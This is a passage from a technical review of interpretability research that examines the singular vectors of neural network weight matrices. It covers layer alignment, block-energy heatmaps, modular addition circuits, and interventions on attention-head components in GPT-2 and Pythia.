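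Sharing directions does not always cause such confusion, and a head can distinguish features that its SVD fails to identify. Consider three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane:

x1 = (1, 0)

x2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

x3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

At most two directions in a plane can be mutually orthogonal, so the three features cannot all be singular vectors. If one singular vector matches x1, the other has an absolute cosine of 0.87 with both x2 and x3. If both singular vectors are instead at 45° to x1, they each have an absolute cosine of 0.71 with x1, and one has an absolute cosine of 0.97 with x2 and the other with x3.

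Suppose the key features have the same three directions, and the head should match each query feature with its counterpart equally strongly. The identity matrix does this, giving every correct pair a score of 1 and every incorrect pair −0.5. But both of its singular values are 1, so the SVD does not single out any directions in the plane.

A small imbalance between the features makes the leading singular vector unique but hardly more informative. This QK matrix is proportional to the sum of x x^T over the three features. Increasing the term for x1 by 5 per cent makes the leading singular vector match x1 exactly, and increasing the term for x2 instead makes it match x2. Someone looking at the heatmap would then find one perfectly aligned feature and could easily overlook two others that matter almost as much.

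These three features are isotropic, so the first theorem guarantees exact alignment for a head that attends to only one of them. The difficulty arises only when one head uses all three.

### A circle needs a pair of directions

Modular addition is a test case where the task is known and the network's algorithm can be worked out afterwards. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One network uses an embedding table to convert each number into a vector, then adds the two vectors. It then applies two linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, and an unembedding table that scores the 59 possible answers.

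The network arranged the numbers around several circles. On each circle, a number a has the position (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. Adding the positions of a and b gives

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this vector depends on a + b, but its angle is half of what is required, and the factor in front can reverse it. ReLUs can compute absolute values, which remove the sign, and |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which doubles the angle. The unembedding table then gives the correct answer the highest score. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because it depends on which slice of the circle contains the midpoint of the two inputs.

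To find the algorithm in the weights, they expressed the first layer's input weights in the principal directions of the embedding table, and the second layer's output weights in those of the unembedding table. The two heatmaps showed that most hidden channels had substantial weights on only two principal directions, both from the same circle. Each of these channels therefore contributed to one copy of the algorithm, and the copies interfered little with one another.

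The researchers also checked that these blocks computed the right function. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100 per cent, so they could treat everything after the first ReLU as linear. For one circle, 44 hidden channels had weights above 0.1. When they fed this block points at angle t around the circle, one of its outputs closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2). Apart from a fixed shift and scale, this is the cosine of the doubled angle that the algorithm needs.

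This is good evidence that a heatmap can expose a circuit when its rows and columns use a suitable basis. But the basis came from the embedding and unembedding tables rather than from the SVD of each layer, which could have obscured the pattern. The incoming weights that Zhong and colleagues list for the 44 channels form a 44-by-2 matrix with singular values of about 6.01 and 5.98. These values are less than 1 per cent apart, so the individual singular vectors are poorly determined within the plane of the circle. If another circle had nearly the same strength, the SVD could also mix the two planes.

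Knowing the task was not enough to predict which algorithm a network would learn. Some networks with attention used a different one, the Clock algorithm, which multiplies coordinates to add the angles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The domino pattern comes from one network that was unusually easy to interpret.

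### Outliers that carry no signal

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) shows that training can produce outlying singular values in directions unrelated to the target.

In a teacher–student experiment, a known function, the teacher, generated the answers that a student network had to learn. Each input was a vector of 1,000 independent normal random numbers, and the teacher computed the hyperbolic tangent of the input's component along a single direction. The student had 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained for 2,000 steps, with one new example per step.

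Demir and Doğan knew the teacher's direction, so they could split the student's first-layer weights into a part that reads this direction and a remainder that reads only directions orthogonal to it. The remainder receives no information about the target. It began as a random matrix whose largest singular value was about 2, and by the end of training that value had grown to about 8, on average over five runs.

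Each training step explains a little of this growth. It changes the remainder by

−(learning rate ÷ number of neurons) × v g^T

Here g is the part of the current input that is orthogonal to the teacher's direction, and v lists the strength of the update to each neuron. A neuron's entry in v is the network's error times the neuron's output weight times the slope of its activation function. The vector g points in a new random direction at every step, but the entries of v are related because they share the same error and their averages depend on the input's component along the teacher's direction.

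In the simplest case, v = c q, where q is a fixed pattern and c is a number that differs at each step. The accumulated change is then q multiplied by a single row vector, which is a weighted sum of all the random vectors g. This gives one pair of singular directions, in which the output side is a coordinated pattern across neurons and the input side comes from the random inputs that happened to occur during training.

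The general case involves several patterns, and Demir and Doğan prove that a limited number of components can approximate them. Their proofs cover the mechanism for smooth, bounded activation functions. The evidence for ReLU networks, including the measured outlier, comes from simulations.

The outlier was large. Its squared singular value was about 40 per cent of that of the part that reads the teacher's direction (the singular values were about 8 and 12.6). Demir and Doğan measured it after removing the teacher's direction, so its appearance in the full weight matrix would depend on which neurons it drives. If the two parts drove orthogonal patterns of neurons, the full matrix would have a second outlier unrelated to the target, which an analyst who equated outliers with signal would mistake for signal. If they drove the same pattern, they would merge into one outlier, and the analyst would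 take its input direction for the teacher's, although the two would be about 32 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.85).

A second training run could expose the mistake. The random inputs are spread evenly over the directions orthogonal to the teacher's, so the outlier's input direction would differ between runs, while the teacher's direction would recur. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would not expose the mistake, because the outlier does come from training.

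The outlier can also make predictions worse. Random variation in the input along this direction moves many neurons together, so their errors do not average out. In the ReLU simulations, test error fell when the researchers stopped the remainder's directions from changing. But this also kept the remainder from growing, so the experiment does not isolate the harm done by the outlier.

Outliers can also carry signal. Earlier studies of one or a few large training steps typically found them in directions that the teacher used. The size of a singular value alone is not enough to tell whether an outlier carries signal.

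### From toy models to GPT-2 and Pythia

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, Franco and colleagues derived a prediction that they could test without them. An attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of singular vectors:

r^T Ω s = Σ σ_k (r · u_k)(v_k · s)

If the two tokens contain only a few features of interest, and each feature matches a singular vector, a few terms should account for most of the score. Franco and Crovella had already used this sparse decomposition to trace circuits in GPT-2. Attention depends on how a key's score compares with other keys' scores, so the group decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. In the toy model, the decomposition became sparse during training when features of interest were present and stayed spread out when they were absent.

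The group then tested Pythia-160M on a prompt in which Simon and Andrew are at a restaurant and Simon gives a basketball to someone. The model should continue with "Andrew". They examined 12 heads that earlier research had linked to this task, using a measure of sparsity that equals 1 when all n terms have the same size and 1/n when only one is nonzero:

(average absolute term)² ÷ (average squared term)

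The measure fell during training, much as in the toy model, although some heads remained less sparse than others. In the control that provides the strongest evidence, the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but left the singular values unchanged, and the measure no longer fell. The sparsity therefore depends on how the tokens line up with the head's particular singular vectors, and a few large singular values cannot explain it.

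A second measure, the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full score difference, is less convincing. In Pythia, one to four terms were typically enough by the end of training, and the count was also small for most of the GPT-2 heads examined on 128 prompts. But the count can be low even when the decomposition isn't sparse, because negative terms can cancel much of the positive terms' sum. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −4, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it. These heads have 64 dimensions, and among 64 independent normal random numbers with a positive total, the three largest are typically enough to reach that total.

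Alignment leads to sparsity, but sparsity can also have other causes, so finding it does not prove alignment. For example, two features that always occur together could produce one large term along a singular vector that mixes them. Franco and colleagues raise the possibility that some singular vectors follow a direction that many features share. Their test is evidence that a head's singular vectors are related to the tokens the head compares, but it does not identify any individual feature.

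The favourable results from small models apply to large ones only where the same conditions hold. The toy heads had few feature pairs of interest, usually with different strengths and one partner per feature. Nobody knows how often heads in language models meet these conditions, and the evidence from GPT-2 suggests that its features are far from evenly spread. The tests on real models cover one task in two models with fewer than 200 million parameters each. The limits set by orthogonality, rank and equal singular values are more certain to apply to large models, because they hold for any matrix.

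## Measurements of trained networks

The features of an ordinary trained network are unknown, but researchers can still measure how well the directions of its layers match. Their results seem to disagree, but the studies used different measures, and each measure can miss structure that another detects. Liu and colleagues found clear blocks in four large models, while researchers who followed neighbouring layers through training found only weak alignment. A third group found strong alignment across many layers at once, but in matrices that depend on the input as well as the weights.

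### Block patterns in four large models

Liu and colleagues examined ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier; Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, two language models with about eight billion weights each; and DiT-XL-2-512, a transformer that generates images by removing noise step by step. For each pair of layers, they clustered the rows of the output-realised matrix and drew its block-energy heatmap, then repeated both steps for the scale-free version.

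All four models showed diagonal or block-dominant patterns. The published figures show one Qwen3-8B pair at two effective-rank windows, with similar blocks in both. They also show layer 8 of ResNet50 at the 25ER window. Other panels use a preset number of groups or show the measurement repeated at different depths. The captions don't name the attention or feed-forward matrices used for the language-model heatmaps, although the group's own protocol requires this.

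The evidence is mostly visual. The paper does not give numerical margins for these pairs, the share of energy in the noise, or heatmaps from untrained, shuffled or random networks. The group recommends these controls and lists the numbers a complete test would need. Without them, the group regards the figures as measurements consistent with the theory, not as proof that any pair of layers meets the conditions of the theorems.

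The group also gives a way to check the one-third condition on overlap from a block-energy heatmap. Let e_i be the total energy of row group i, and m the core margin of groups i and j. The pair passes if

e_i E_ij + e_j E_ji < m²/9

The left side is the energy that each group has in the other's active columns. This includes all the energy in their shared columns, so if the left side is below m²/9, the coherent overlap must be below m/3. The reverse doesn't hold. In the worked example with input channels as columns, the left side is 1.15 and the right side is 0.62, so the pair fails this check even though it has no shared columns and passes the direct test. The check also needs the core margin and the group energies, which the heatmap's colours don't show.

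### Blocks that come from one layer

Without a control, it is hard to tell whether the blocks reflect a match between two layers or a pattern within the second layer. If the current layer's directions span the whole space between the layers and the window keeps them all, then

(W_next U_current)(W_next U_current)^T = W_next W_next^T

The left side contains the dot products between the rows of the output-realised matrix, and the right side contains those between the next layer's rows. Because the two sides are equal, cosine clustering finds the same row groups whatever the current layer's directions are. With a smaller window, the groups depend on the subspace the window covers, but not on the individual directions inside it.

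The individual directions affect the columns, but even random directions can produce a block pattern. Suppose the next layer's output channels form eight groups. Channels in the same group have proportional weights, and channels in different groups have unrelated weights. If the current layer's directions are random, all the rows of a group share one profile across the columns, with approximately normal entries. The strongest 27 per cent of the columns then hold 75 per cent of the profile's energy. At a 75 per cent threshold, the diagonal cells of the block-energy heatmap are about 0.75, and the other cells average about 0.27.

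This heatmap would look block-dominant even though the two layers match no better than chance. The energies of the core and the overlap would show the problem. Only about 11 per cent of a group's active columns would be private to that group, so the core would hold about 8 per cent of the energy and the overlap about 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues also recommend, among other controls, rotating the current layer's directions at random. If the blocks look much the same afterwards, they don't depend on a match between individual directions.

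### Neighbouring layers during training

Yunis, Patel and colleagues measured alignment more directly in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (2024). They plotted the absolute values of the first 100 diagonal cells of the overlap matrix during training. The first cell compares the current layer's strongest output direction with the next layer's strongest input direction, the second cell compares the second strongest of each, and so on. For comparisons across a whole network, they averaged the first ten cells.

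They trained four networks, with three runs of each:

| Network | Task | Matrices in the detailed plot |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Classify CIFAR-10 images | 11th and 12th convolutional layers |
| UNet, a convolutional network | Generate handwritten digits | 3rd and 4th convolutional layers |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Recognise speech | Input matrices of the 3rd and 4th layers |
| Transformer with 12 layers | Predict text | Two feed-forward matrices of the 8th layer |

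The layers were not aligned at initialisation, contrary to the balancing assumption in the theory of linear networks. Shortly after training began, a weak alignment appeared among the strongest directions, then became more diffuse. Alignment showed no common trend with depth across the four networks. The plots begin at initialisation, so each run has its own untrained baseline.

The group generally chose comparisons that favoured alignment. For an LSTM layer, which stores four matrices together, they used the matrix with the highest alignment. For convolutional layers, they compared the earlier layer's output with the central position of the next layer's filter, because the filter's edges matched less well on average.

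Using only the central position may also have lowered the scores. An input singular vector of a 3-by-3 convolutional layer has an entry for every channel at each of nine positions. If its squared length is spread evenly over the positions, the central part has length 1/3, so its dot product with a unit vector can't exceed 1/3. The group doesn't describe rescaling this part to length one. Without rescaling, the VGG and UNet scores would understate how well the directions match at that position. Meller and Berkouk avoid this limit in their graph by summing the squares over all positions.

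In the transformer, the score formed bands across the depth of the network. Yunis and colleagues attribute the bands to alignment between the query and key matrices, which are the two factors of a QK matrix and have no nonlinearity between them. The theory of linear networks gives a reason to expect this alignment, as it does for the factors of an OV matrix. This reason is only rough because the group used AdamW, a version of Adam. The bands concern two matrices within one attention head, not a signal that one layer passes to the next.

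Chance alone would also produce faint bands. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.10 in the 64 dimensions of each head in this transformer, and about 0.03 in the 768 dimensions used for comparisons outside the heads. A band is evidence of learning only to the extent that it is stronger than it was at the start of training.

### When alignment becomes stronger

Some of the group's experiments produced clearer alignment. In one, they trained the same four-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both versions fitted their training data perfectly. With true labels, the middle layers became and stayed aligned, even without weight decay, but with random labels their alignment disappeared with more training.

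The architecture and the images were the same in both cases, so layer shapes cannot explain the difference, and the alignment depended on the relationship between images and labels. The experiment doesn't identify what any aligned direction represents. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a doctoral thesis that continues this research, reports similar but weaker results for VGG and an LSTM. The LSTM comparison is less clean because the network did not fit the random labels perfectly.

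Strong weight decay also increased alignment, mainly in the transformer. The 2024 paper describes a tighter match among the strongest directions when weight decay is large, but the thesis reports particularly tight alignment only at the highest setting, 10, which is a hundred times the value the group normally used for its transformer. The result fits the theory in one respect, since weight decay removes the initial mismatch between adjacent linear layers. But because the setting was extreme, the result provides little evidence about transformers trained in the usual way.

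A third case involves grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and compared its embedding table with its first attention matrix. Alignment appeared early in training between singular vectors with mid-sized singular values, then gradually moved up the diagonal towards those with the largest. The sudden improvement on new examples coincided with a drop in the number of large singular values.

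The thesis repeats the experiment with a 12-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. That network also shifted to fewer strong singular values when it began to generalise, but alignment did not move up the diagonal, so the movement may be specific to modular addition or to the architecture used for it. Individual cells are also hard to interpret in modular addition, because networks often use circles for this task, and these can leave the singular vectors poorly determined within a plane.

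### Larger language models

Yunis also examined four Pythia language models, with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights. Pythia checkpoints from throughout training are public, so he could follow the singular vectors without training the models himself. He compared the feed-forward block of the seventh layer, which all four models have. Only the top direction showed alignment, and the alignment appeared much later in training in the largest model.

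The alignment plots were less noisy for larger models. Yunis suggests this is because vectors with more dimensions are more likely to be nearly orthogonal. If so, the cleaner plots don't necessarily mean that larger models learn tidier connections.

A match only in the top direction could also arise because the entries of each leading vector mostly share a sign. Shuffling the hidden channels of one matrix would distinguish this effect from a match between particular channels.

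These models are the closest comparison to the language models that Liu and colleagues studied, but they are smaller, and the detailed plots cover one layer in each. The results are evidence against neighbouring layers always aligning throughout their leading directions, though they don't rule out strong alignment elsewhere in the same models.

### Do the results conflict?

The two sets of results can both be correct, because the measures differ in three ways.

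The diagonal score depends on the order of the directions. Two layers may have all the same directions but in a different order of strength, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues still count as alignment. If no direction has the same position in both orders, the diagonal score is zero, but a heatmap with reordered columns could show the match clearly.

The block-energy heatmap, on the other hand, hides how strong the alignment is. Suppose the next layer's output directions coincide with its output channels, and one part of the overlap matrix is

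[[0.06, 0.01], [0.01, 0.06]]

If the two rows form separate groups, each with its brighter column active, the block energies are 0.97 on the diagonal and 0.03 elsewhere. Cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same energies, because the heatmap divides each row group by its own energy. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.06 between two given directions is not unusual. A block-energy heatmap can therefore look sharp even when the diagonal score is close to chance.

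The third difference is what the rows represent. Liu and colleagues used output channels, so their groups can reflect similarities among the next layer's weights. Yunis and colleagues compared only singular directions, which removes that source of grouping but makes the result sensitive to small gaps between singular values.

Yunis focused on the diagonal because it showed the most signal. This makes a strong match in a different order less likely in the networks he examined, but many small matches could still be spread across a subspace. Near-equal singular values might explain why some matches became diffuse, but this explanation is less convincing for the very top directions, whose singular values grew faster than the rest and whose vectors stabilized earlier.

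The groups also studied different networks, so their results can't be compared pair by pair. A direct comparison would compute both measures and the principal angles on the same matrices, then repeat all three with random directions in place of the current layer's.

### Jacobians in residual networks

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) found much stronger alignment in image classifiers with residual connections, but they measured residual Jacobians instead of weight matrices. A block's residual Jacobian describes how a small change in the block's input changes the result that the block adds to that input.

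Each Jacobian is specific to one input, because another image may activate different neurons. Its singular vectors can match those of other blocks' Jacobians even if, within the block, the output directions of the first weight matrix don't match the input directions of the second.

To compare blocks i and j, Li and Papyan used the leading singular vectors of block j to rewrite the Jacobian of block i:

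U_j^T J_i V_j = (U_j^T U_i) S_i (V_i^T V_j)

If the two blocks have the same singular vectors in the same order, the result is a diagonal matrix of block i's strengths. A second version swaps U_j and V_j. A diagonal pattern in both versions indicates that the blocks share directions and that the leading input and output directions match each other.

One of their main examples was a network with 16 convolutional blocks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes. For one randomly chosen image, they compared the first eight blocks with one another and the last seven with one another, using 30 singular vectors from each block. Almost every pair of blocks showed a clear diagonal. They found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on five image datasets. Untrained networks did not show it, so it comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

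Alignment also disappeared in networks trained without residual connections. A simple calculation suggests why these connections help. Suppose a block multiplies the input's component along some direction by *a*. The residual connection adds back the original component, so the total is 1 + *a* times as large. An equally strong second block that uses the same direction raises this factor to (1 + *a*)², while one that uses an orthogonal direction leaves it at 1 + *a*. Sharing a direction therefore gives more amplification for the same total of squared strengths.

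However, the test requires distant blocks to use the same coordinates, and without residual connections nothing makes them do so. In a balanced linear network, each layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions, but a layer's own input and output directions can be completely different. Both versions of the test would then usually fail, even though every adjacent pair was perfectly aligned. The missing diagonal is good evidence that blocks no longer share one set of directions, but weak evidence about the adjacent matches that an overlap heatmap measures.

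Li and Papyan also found that the top singular value fell with depth, approximately as 1/i for block i once alignment had begun. This explains another observation, that an image's representation moves through the network in nearly equal steps along a straight line. If the component along the shared direction is i before block i, then after the block it is

(1 + 1/i) × i = i + 1

The component therefore grows as 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every block had the same strength, the component would grow exponentially. Li and Papyan prove a version of this result for binary classification, assuming that the linear approximation is exact.

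They also prove that alignment can be optimal in a simplified model where training optimises the Jacobians directly, with a penalty on their squared entries, for a task with two classes. This model has an optimum at which every Jacobian has rank one and all share the same singular vectors. In a real network, training can change the Jacobians only indirectly, through weights that must work for many images. The theorem explains why training might favour alignment, but doesn't show that training must produce it.

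The training settings may explain some of the contrast with the weak alignment in VGG. Li and Papyan used a weight decay of 0.1 for convolutional networks, a thousand times the standard value that Yunis and colleagues used for VGG, and they note that strong weight decay increases the effect. VGG also has no residual connections. Good accuracy doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect, since Li and Papyan's fully connected networks reached only 58 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 30 per cent on CIFAR-100. The results apply to Jacobians on training images, and Li and Papyan warn that other inputs may behave differently. For instance, they observed exponential growth at the boundary between classes.

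They left open whether transformers behave the same way. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) applies the same kind of comparison to blocks of language models. It compares the Jacobians of different blocks at a fixed token position, and also Jacobians at different positions. An overlap heatmap of the weights can't show how positions compare, because it doesn't involve tokens.

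### Directions and image classes

In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the ten leading singular values of the Jacobians were clearly larger than the next ten. Li and Papyan then trained networks on 4, 6, 8, 10 and 100 classes, and the number of aligned directions increased with the number of classes. Varying the task in this way gives better evidence that alignment is linked to the task than observing alignment alone.

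They also saw neural collapse in networks with aligned Jacobians. In neural collapse, a classifier's late layers tend to give all images of a class nearly the same representation, close to the class mean. They suspected that the two phenomena were connected but did not establish how.

For a layer's weights, collapse has a direct consequence. When training with weight decay comes to rest,

λW = −(average of g x^T)

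Here x is the input to the layer, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If every image in a class gives the same x, each row of W is a combination of the class means. With C classes, W then has at most C nonzero singular values, and their input directions lie in the span of the class means.

Individual singular vectors need not correspond to individual classes. In ideal neural collapse, the C class means are equally long and equally far apart once their overall average is subtracted, so they span C − 1 dimensions. If a layer acts only on these differences and treats all classes alike, its C − 1 nonzero singular values are equal, and the SVD can return any orthonormal basis for that subspace. With ten classes, the layer would have nine strong directions, and none has to separate one particular class from the others.

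Yunis and colleagues cite an early attempt to interpret the singular vectors of convolutional layers, in which Praggastis and colleagues (2022) used hypergraphs to relate the vectors to image classes. A hypergraph edge can join any number of nodes, so a class can involve several singular vectors and a vector can contribute to several classes. A singular vector of a hidden layer has no class label, so the link to a class has to come from labelled images or from the network's output layer.

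### Heatmaps of strengths

Some heatmaps in this literature show only singular values. Yunis and colleagues drew one with a row for each weight matrix and a column for each point in training. The colour shows how evenly the matrix's strength is spread over its directions. They first divided each singular value by the sum of all R singular values, which gives shares p₁ to p_R, and then calculated

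−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_R log p_R) ÷ R

They call the sum, before it is divided by R, the effective rank. This differs from the effective-rank window, which is a number of directions to keep. The score fell during training in nearly all the matrices of the four networks, which means a smaller share of directions came to hold most of the strength.

The heatmap also contained bands and blocks, some of which the group attributed to differences between layer types. They thought the blocks in VGG probably came from differences in the number of channels, and the formula supports this. The score is 0.065 for a matrix with 64 equal singular values and 0.012 for one with 512. Two layers can therefore have very different colours even if the singular values within each layer are all equal.

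Randomly rotating the singular vectors of every layer would not change this heatmap or any clustering of layers by their singular values alone. Such clusters can show that layers have similar distributions of strength, but not whether one layer writes along the directions that another reads.

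## Interventions on singular directions in language models

A singular direction can look meaningful but have no effect on a model's behavior, so researchers test it by removing or changing it in a running model and measuring the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which a learned component of an attention layer's query weights responds strongly to forms of "to be". On some of these tokens the response has no effect, because a query component influences attention only when an earlier token activates a matching key component.

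Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for the model's behavior, and removing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Neither test shows that the direction matters more than others, since removing any part of a network may do some damage. Showing that requires removing comparable directions, ideally the same number of random directions with the same strength, and finding that they matter less. The two tests can also give different results. If two heads write the same signal and either would be enough, removing one changes little, even though each is sufficient.

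### Reading directions as tokens

In 2022, researchers began interpreting the singular vectors of GPT-2 models as tokens. A language model's unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream vector into a score for every token. The output singular vectors of an OV matrix have the same number of coordinates as that vector, so multiplying them by the unembedding matrix also gives token scores. For many vectors in the later layers, the highest-scoring tokens had an obvious theme, such as fire or newspapers, while vectors from random matrices had none. These themes are evidence of what a head could write to the residual stream, but they don't establish what it writes on real text.

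The next step was to edit the weights by subtracting one term of the SVD, σ u v^T, which removes one pair of directions and leaves the others unchanged. Removing the fire direction from a late attention head made the word "fire" less likely after a prompt where it was the expected next word, and the drop was larger than when other directions were removed from the same head. This comparison is a simple test of specificity. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because many layers contribute to it.

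Other researchers objected that many of the singular values were close together, which leaves the individual vectors poorly determined. They also objected that an SVD returns too few directions to represent all the features in superposition. One suggestion was to remove every unreadable direction from the model, and then every readable one, to see whether the model depends on the directions people can describe.

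### Composition scores between attention heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) started from links between attention heads that earlier research had established. Most of its experiments used GPT-2 Small and the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A duplicate-token head responds to the second "John", inhibition heads pass the signal on, and a mover head then attends to "Mary" and copies it. The mover head in this study is 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), and the inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

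To look for these links in the weights, the group used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced for their two-layer transformer:

score = |W_later W_earlier| ÷ (|W_later| × |W_earlier|)

Here |W| is the size of a matrix W, and W_earlier is the earlier head's OV matrix. W_later is the later head's OV matrix if the signal affects what the head copies, or its QK matrix if the signal affects where the head attends.

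The score was too noisy to be useful on whole matrices, where pairs of heads with a known link did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The group therefore split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each separately.

A short calculation shows why this helps. If component i writes along the unit vector u_i, its strength cancels out of the score:

score_i = |W_later u_i| ÷ |W_later|

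The square of this score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between u_i and the directions the later head reads, with the later head's squared singular values as weights. It condenses one column of a target-weighted overlap matrix into a single number. The whole-matrix score averages these numbers again, with the earlier head's singular values s_i as strengths:

score² = (s1² score1² + s2² score2² + …) ÷ (s1² + s2² + …)

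Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components in a 768-dimensional residual stream. One scores 0.30 and the others score 0.036, the typical value for a random direction. The whole head then scores 0.052. Although one component scores about eight times higher than the rest, it raises the head's score by less than 50%, and unrelated differences between heads can easily hide that increase.

The results for individual components were much clearer. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components, whereas the largest of 64 normal random numbers is usually two to three above. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and the duplicate-token head had two. The dominant components did not always have the largest singular values. In head 7.9, the dominant one ranked seventh, so a heatmap limited to the first few directions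 would have left it out.

The method missed a link that Merullo and colleagues tested between a previous-token head and an induction head, which together continue repeated sequences. No single component stood out in GPT-2 Small, although Elhage and colleagues had found this kind of link in their small transformer. A flat row of composition scores is therefore weak evidence that two heads are unconnected.

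### Removing and scaling the components

To test whether the components matter, the group set one singular value to zero at a time and ran the edited model. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the other name. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. The group also removed the other components of the same heads for comparison, and found that the effect came mostly from one or two components per head.

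These drops are modest, but several inhibition heads contribute to the same signal, so the model can partly do without any one of them. In a more informative test, the researchers did the opposite and removed all but one component from each inhibition head. When they kept the components that composed most strongly with the mover head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept the component with the largest singular value in each head, it fell to 0.04. A single direction per head was thus enough for almost half the effect, provided it was chosen by its match with the later head rather than by its singular value. The researchers also chose the matching components partly for their effect on the inhibition score, so the comparison somewhat favours those components.

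The group then replaced a head's output with a multiple of one component's output direction. They used 200 prompts, with the correct name first in half of them and second in the other half. For head 8.10, moving the output one way along this direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt, so the signal must concern position. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

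These interventions can mislead because a change along a direction may affect behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues had measured this problem on the same task. Merullo and colleagues repeated their test by swapping the values along the inhibition directions between nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5 per cent of the gap between the model's scores for the two names and changed the model's prediction to the other name in 35 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had reported 111.5 and 45.1 per cent for a direction they had optimised for this purpose, and −8 and 0 per cent for a baseline. The inhibition directions, which were taken from the weights, came fairly close to the optimised one.

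The components also helped to explain why GPT-2 Small struggles when a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one, and leaves the model to name the one not repeated. The researchers varied the outputs of three inhibition components over a grid of values. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Setting the components to a suitable region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unedited model achieved with four. The gain shows that these directions can control which object the model names. It does not show that the model could have found the answer by itself, because the edit used the position of the correct answer.

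### A strong match with an unclear function

Merullo and colleagues also tried to find circuits from the weights alone. They started from one inhibition component of head 7.9 and looked for the heads with the highest composition scores. The known members of the circuit stood out more clearly than they did with whole matrices, but the researchers judged this by eye and already knew where to start.

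The search also found a strong match outside the known circuit. Among the earlier heads, head 8.3 had the component that composed most strongly with the mover head. Removing that component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so it hardly matters for the task that explained the other matches.

Further tests suggested that head 8.3 attends to plausible continuations. After a verb such as "reading", it gave suitable nouns such as "book" about 35 per cent of its attention on average, compared with about 5 per cent for unsuitable ones. Adding a large multiple of head 8.3's output direction to the residual stream raised the mover head's attention to the token head 8.3 had selected, but only from 9 to 12 per cent on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. The composition score identified a pair of heads worth studying, but the group could still only suggest what the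 link between them does.

### Which directions real inputs use

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) ran prompts through GPT-2 Small instead of comparing weights, and examined which of a head's 64 pairs of singular vectors contributed to its attention. They noted that earlier work had found interpretable singular vectors in OV and feed-forward matrices but not in QK matrices. They proposed interpreting the coordinates of tokens along the QK singular vectors rather than the vectors themselves.

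Each attention score is a sum of 64 terms, and Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. The remaining terms are the largest positive ones, and they account for roughly the whole score. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often two or three. This low count is weak evidence of sparsity because positive and negative terms can cancel.

The recurrence of the same terms is more convincing evidence. Over 256 prompts, inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six terms, and a previous-token head used mainly one. A duplicate-token head used a broad range, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens. When the heads were not attending strongly to any one token, they used a different set of terms that was small and consistent. A heatmap of the weights shows all 64 directions but not which ones a task uses.

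To trace a signal to its source, Franco and Crovella projected what each earlier head had written to a token onto the selected singular vectors. The contribution of a head that wrote the vector o to the query token is

sum of √σ_k × (u_k · o)

over the selected terms. The square root divides each direction's strength equally between the query and the key. The researchers kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70 per cent of the total contribution, then repeated the process from any of these heads that placed more than half its attention on a single token.

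Franco and Crovella started from three mover heads and kept only the connections that appeared in more than 170 of the 256 prompts. The graph had 21 heads and included 11 of the 16 heads from the published circuit that the search could have reached. The other ten may be errors or real contributors that the earlier study missed, and comparing the graph with a published circuit cannot show which. When they traced with whole residual stream vectors instead, the graph lacked most of the known heads. This shows that filtering helps, but a filter made of random directions would better test whether the filter has to use singular vectors.

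### Ablating and boosting a connection

For each connection, Franco and Crovella took the part of the earlier head's output that lay along the later head's selected singular vectors and either subtracted it or added it a second time. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of the later head's other singular vectors, chosen at random. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect names.

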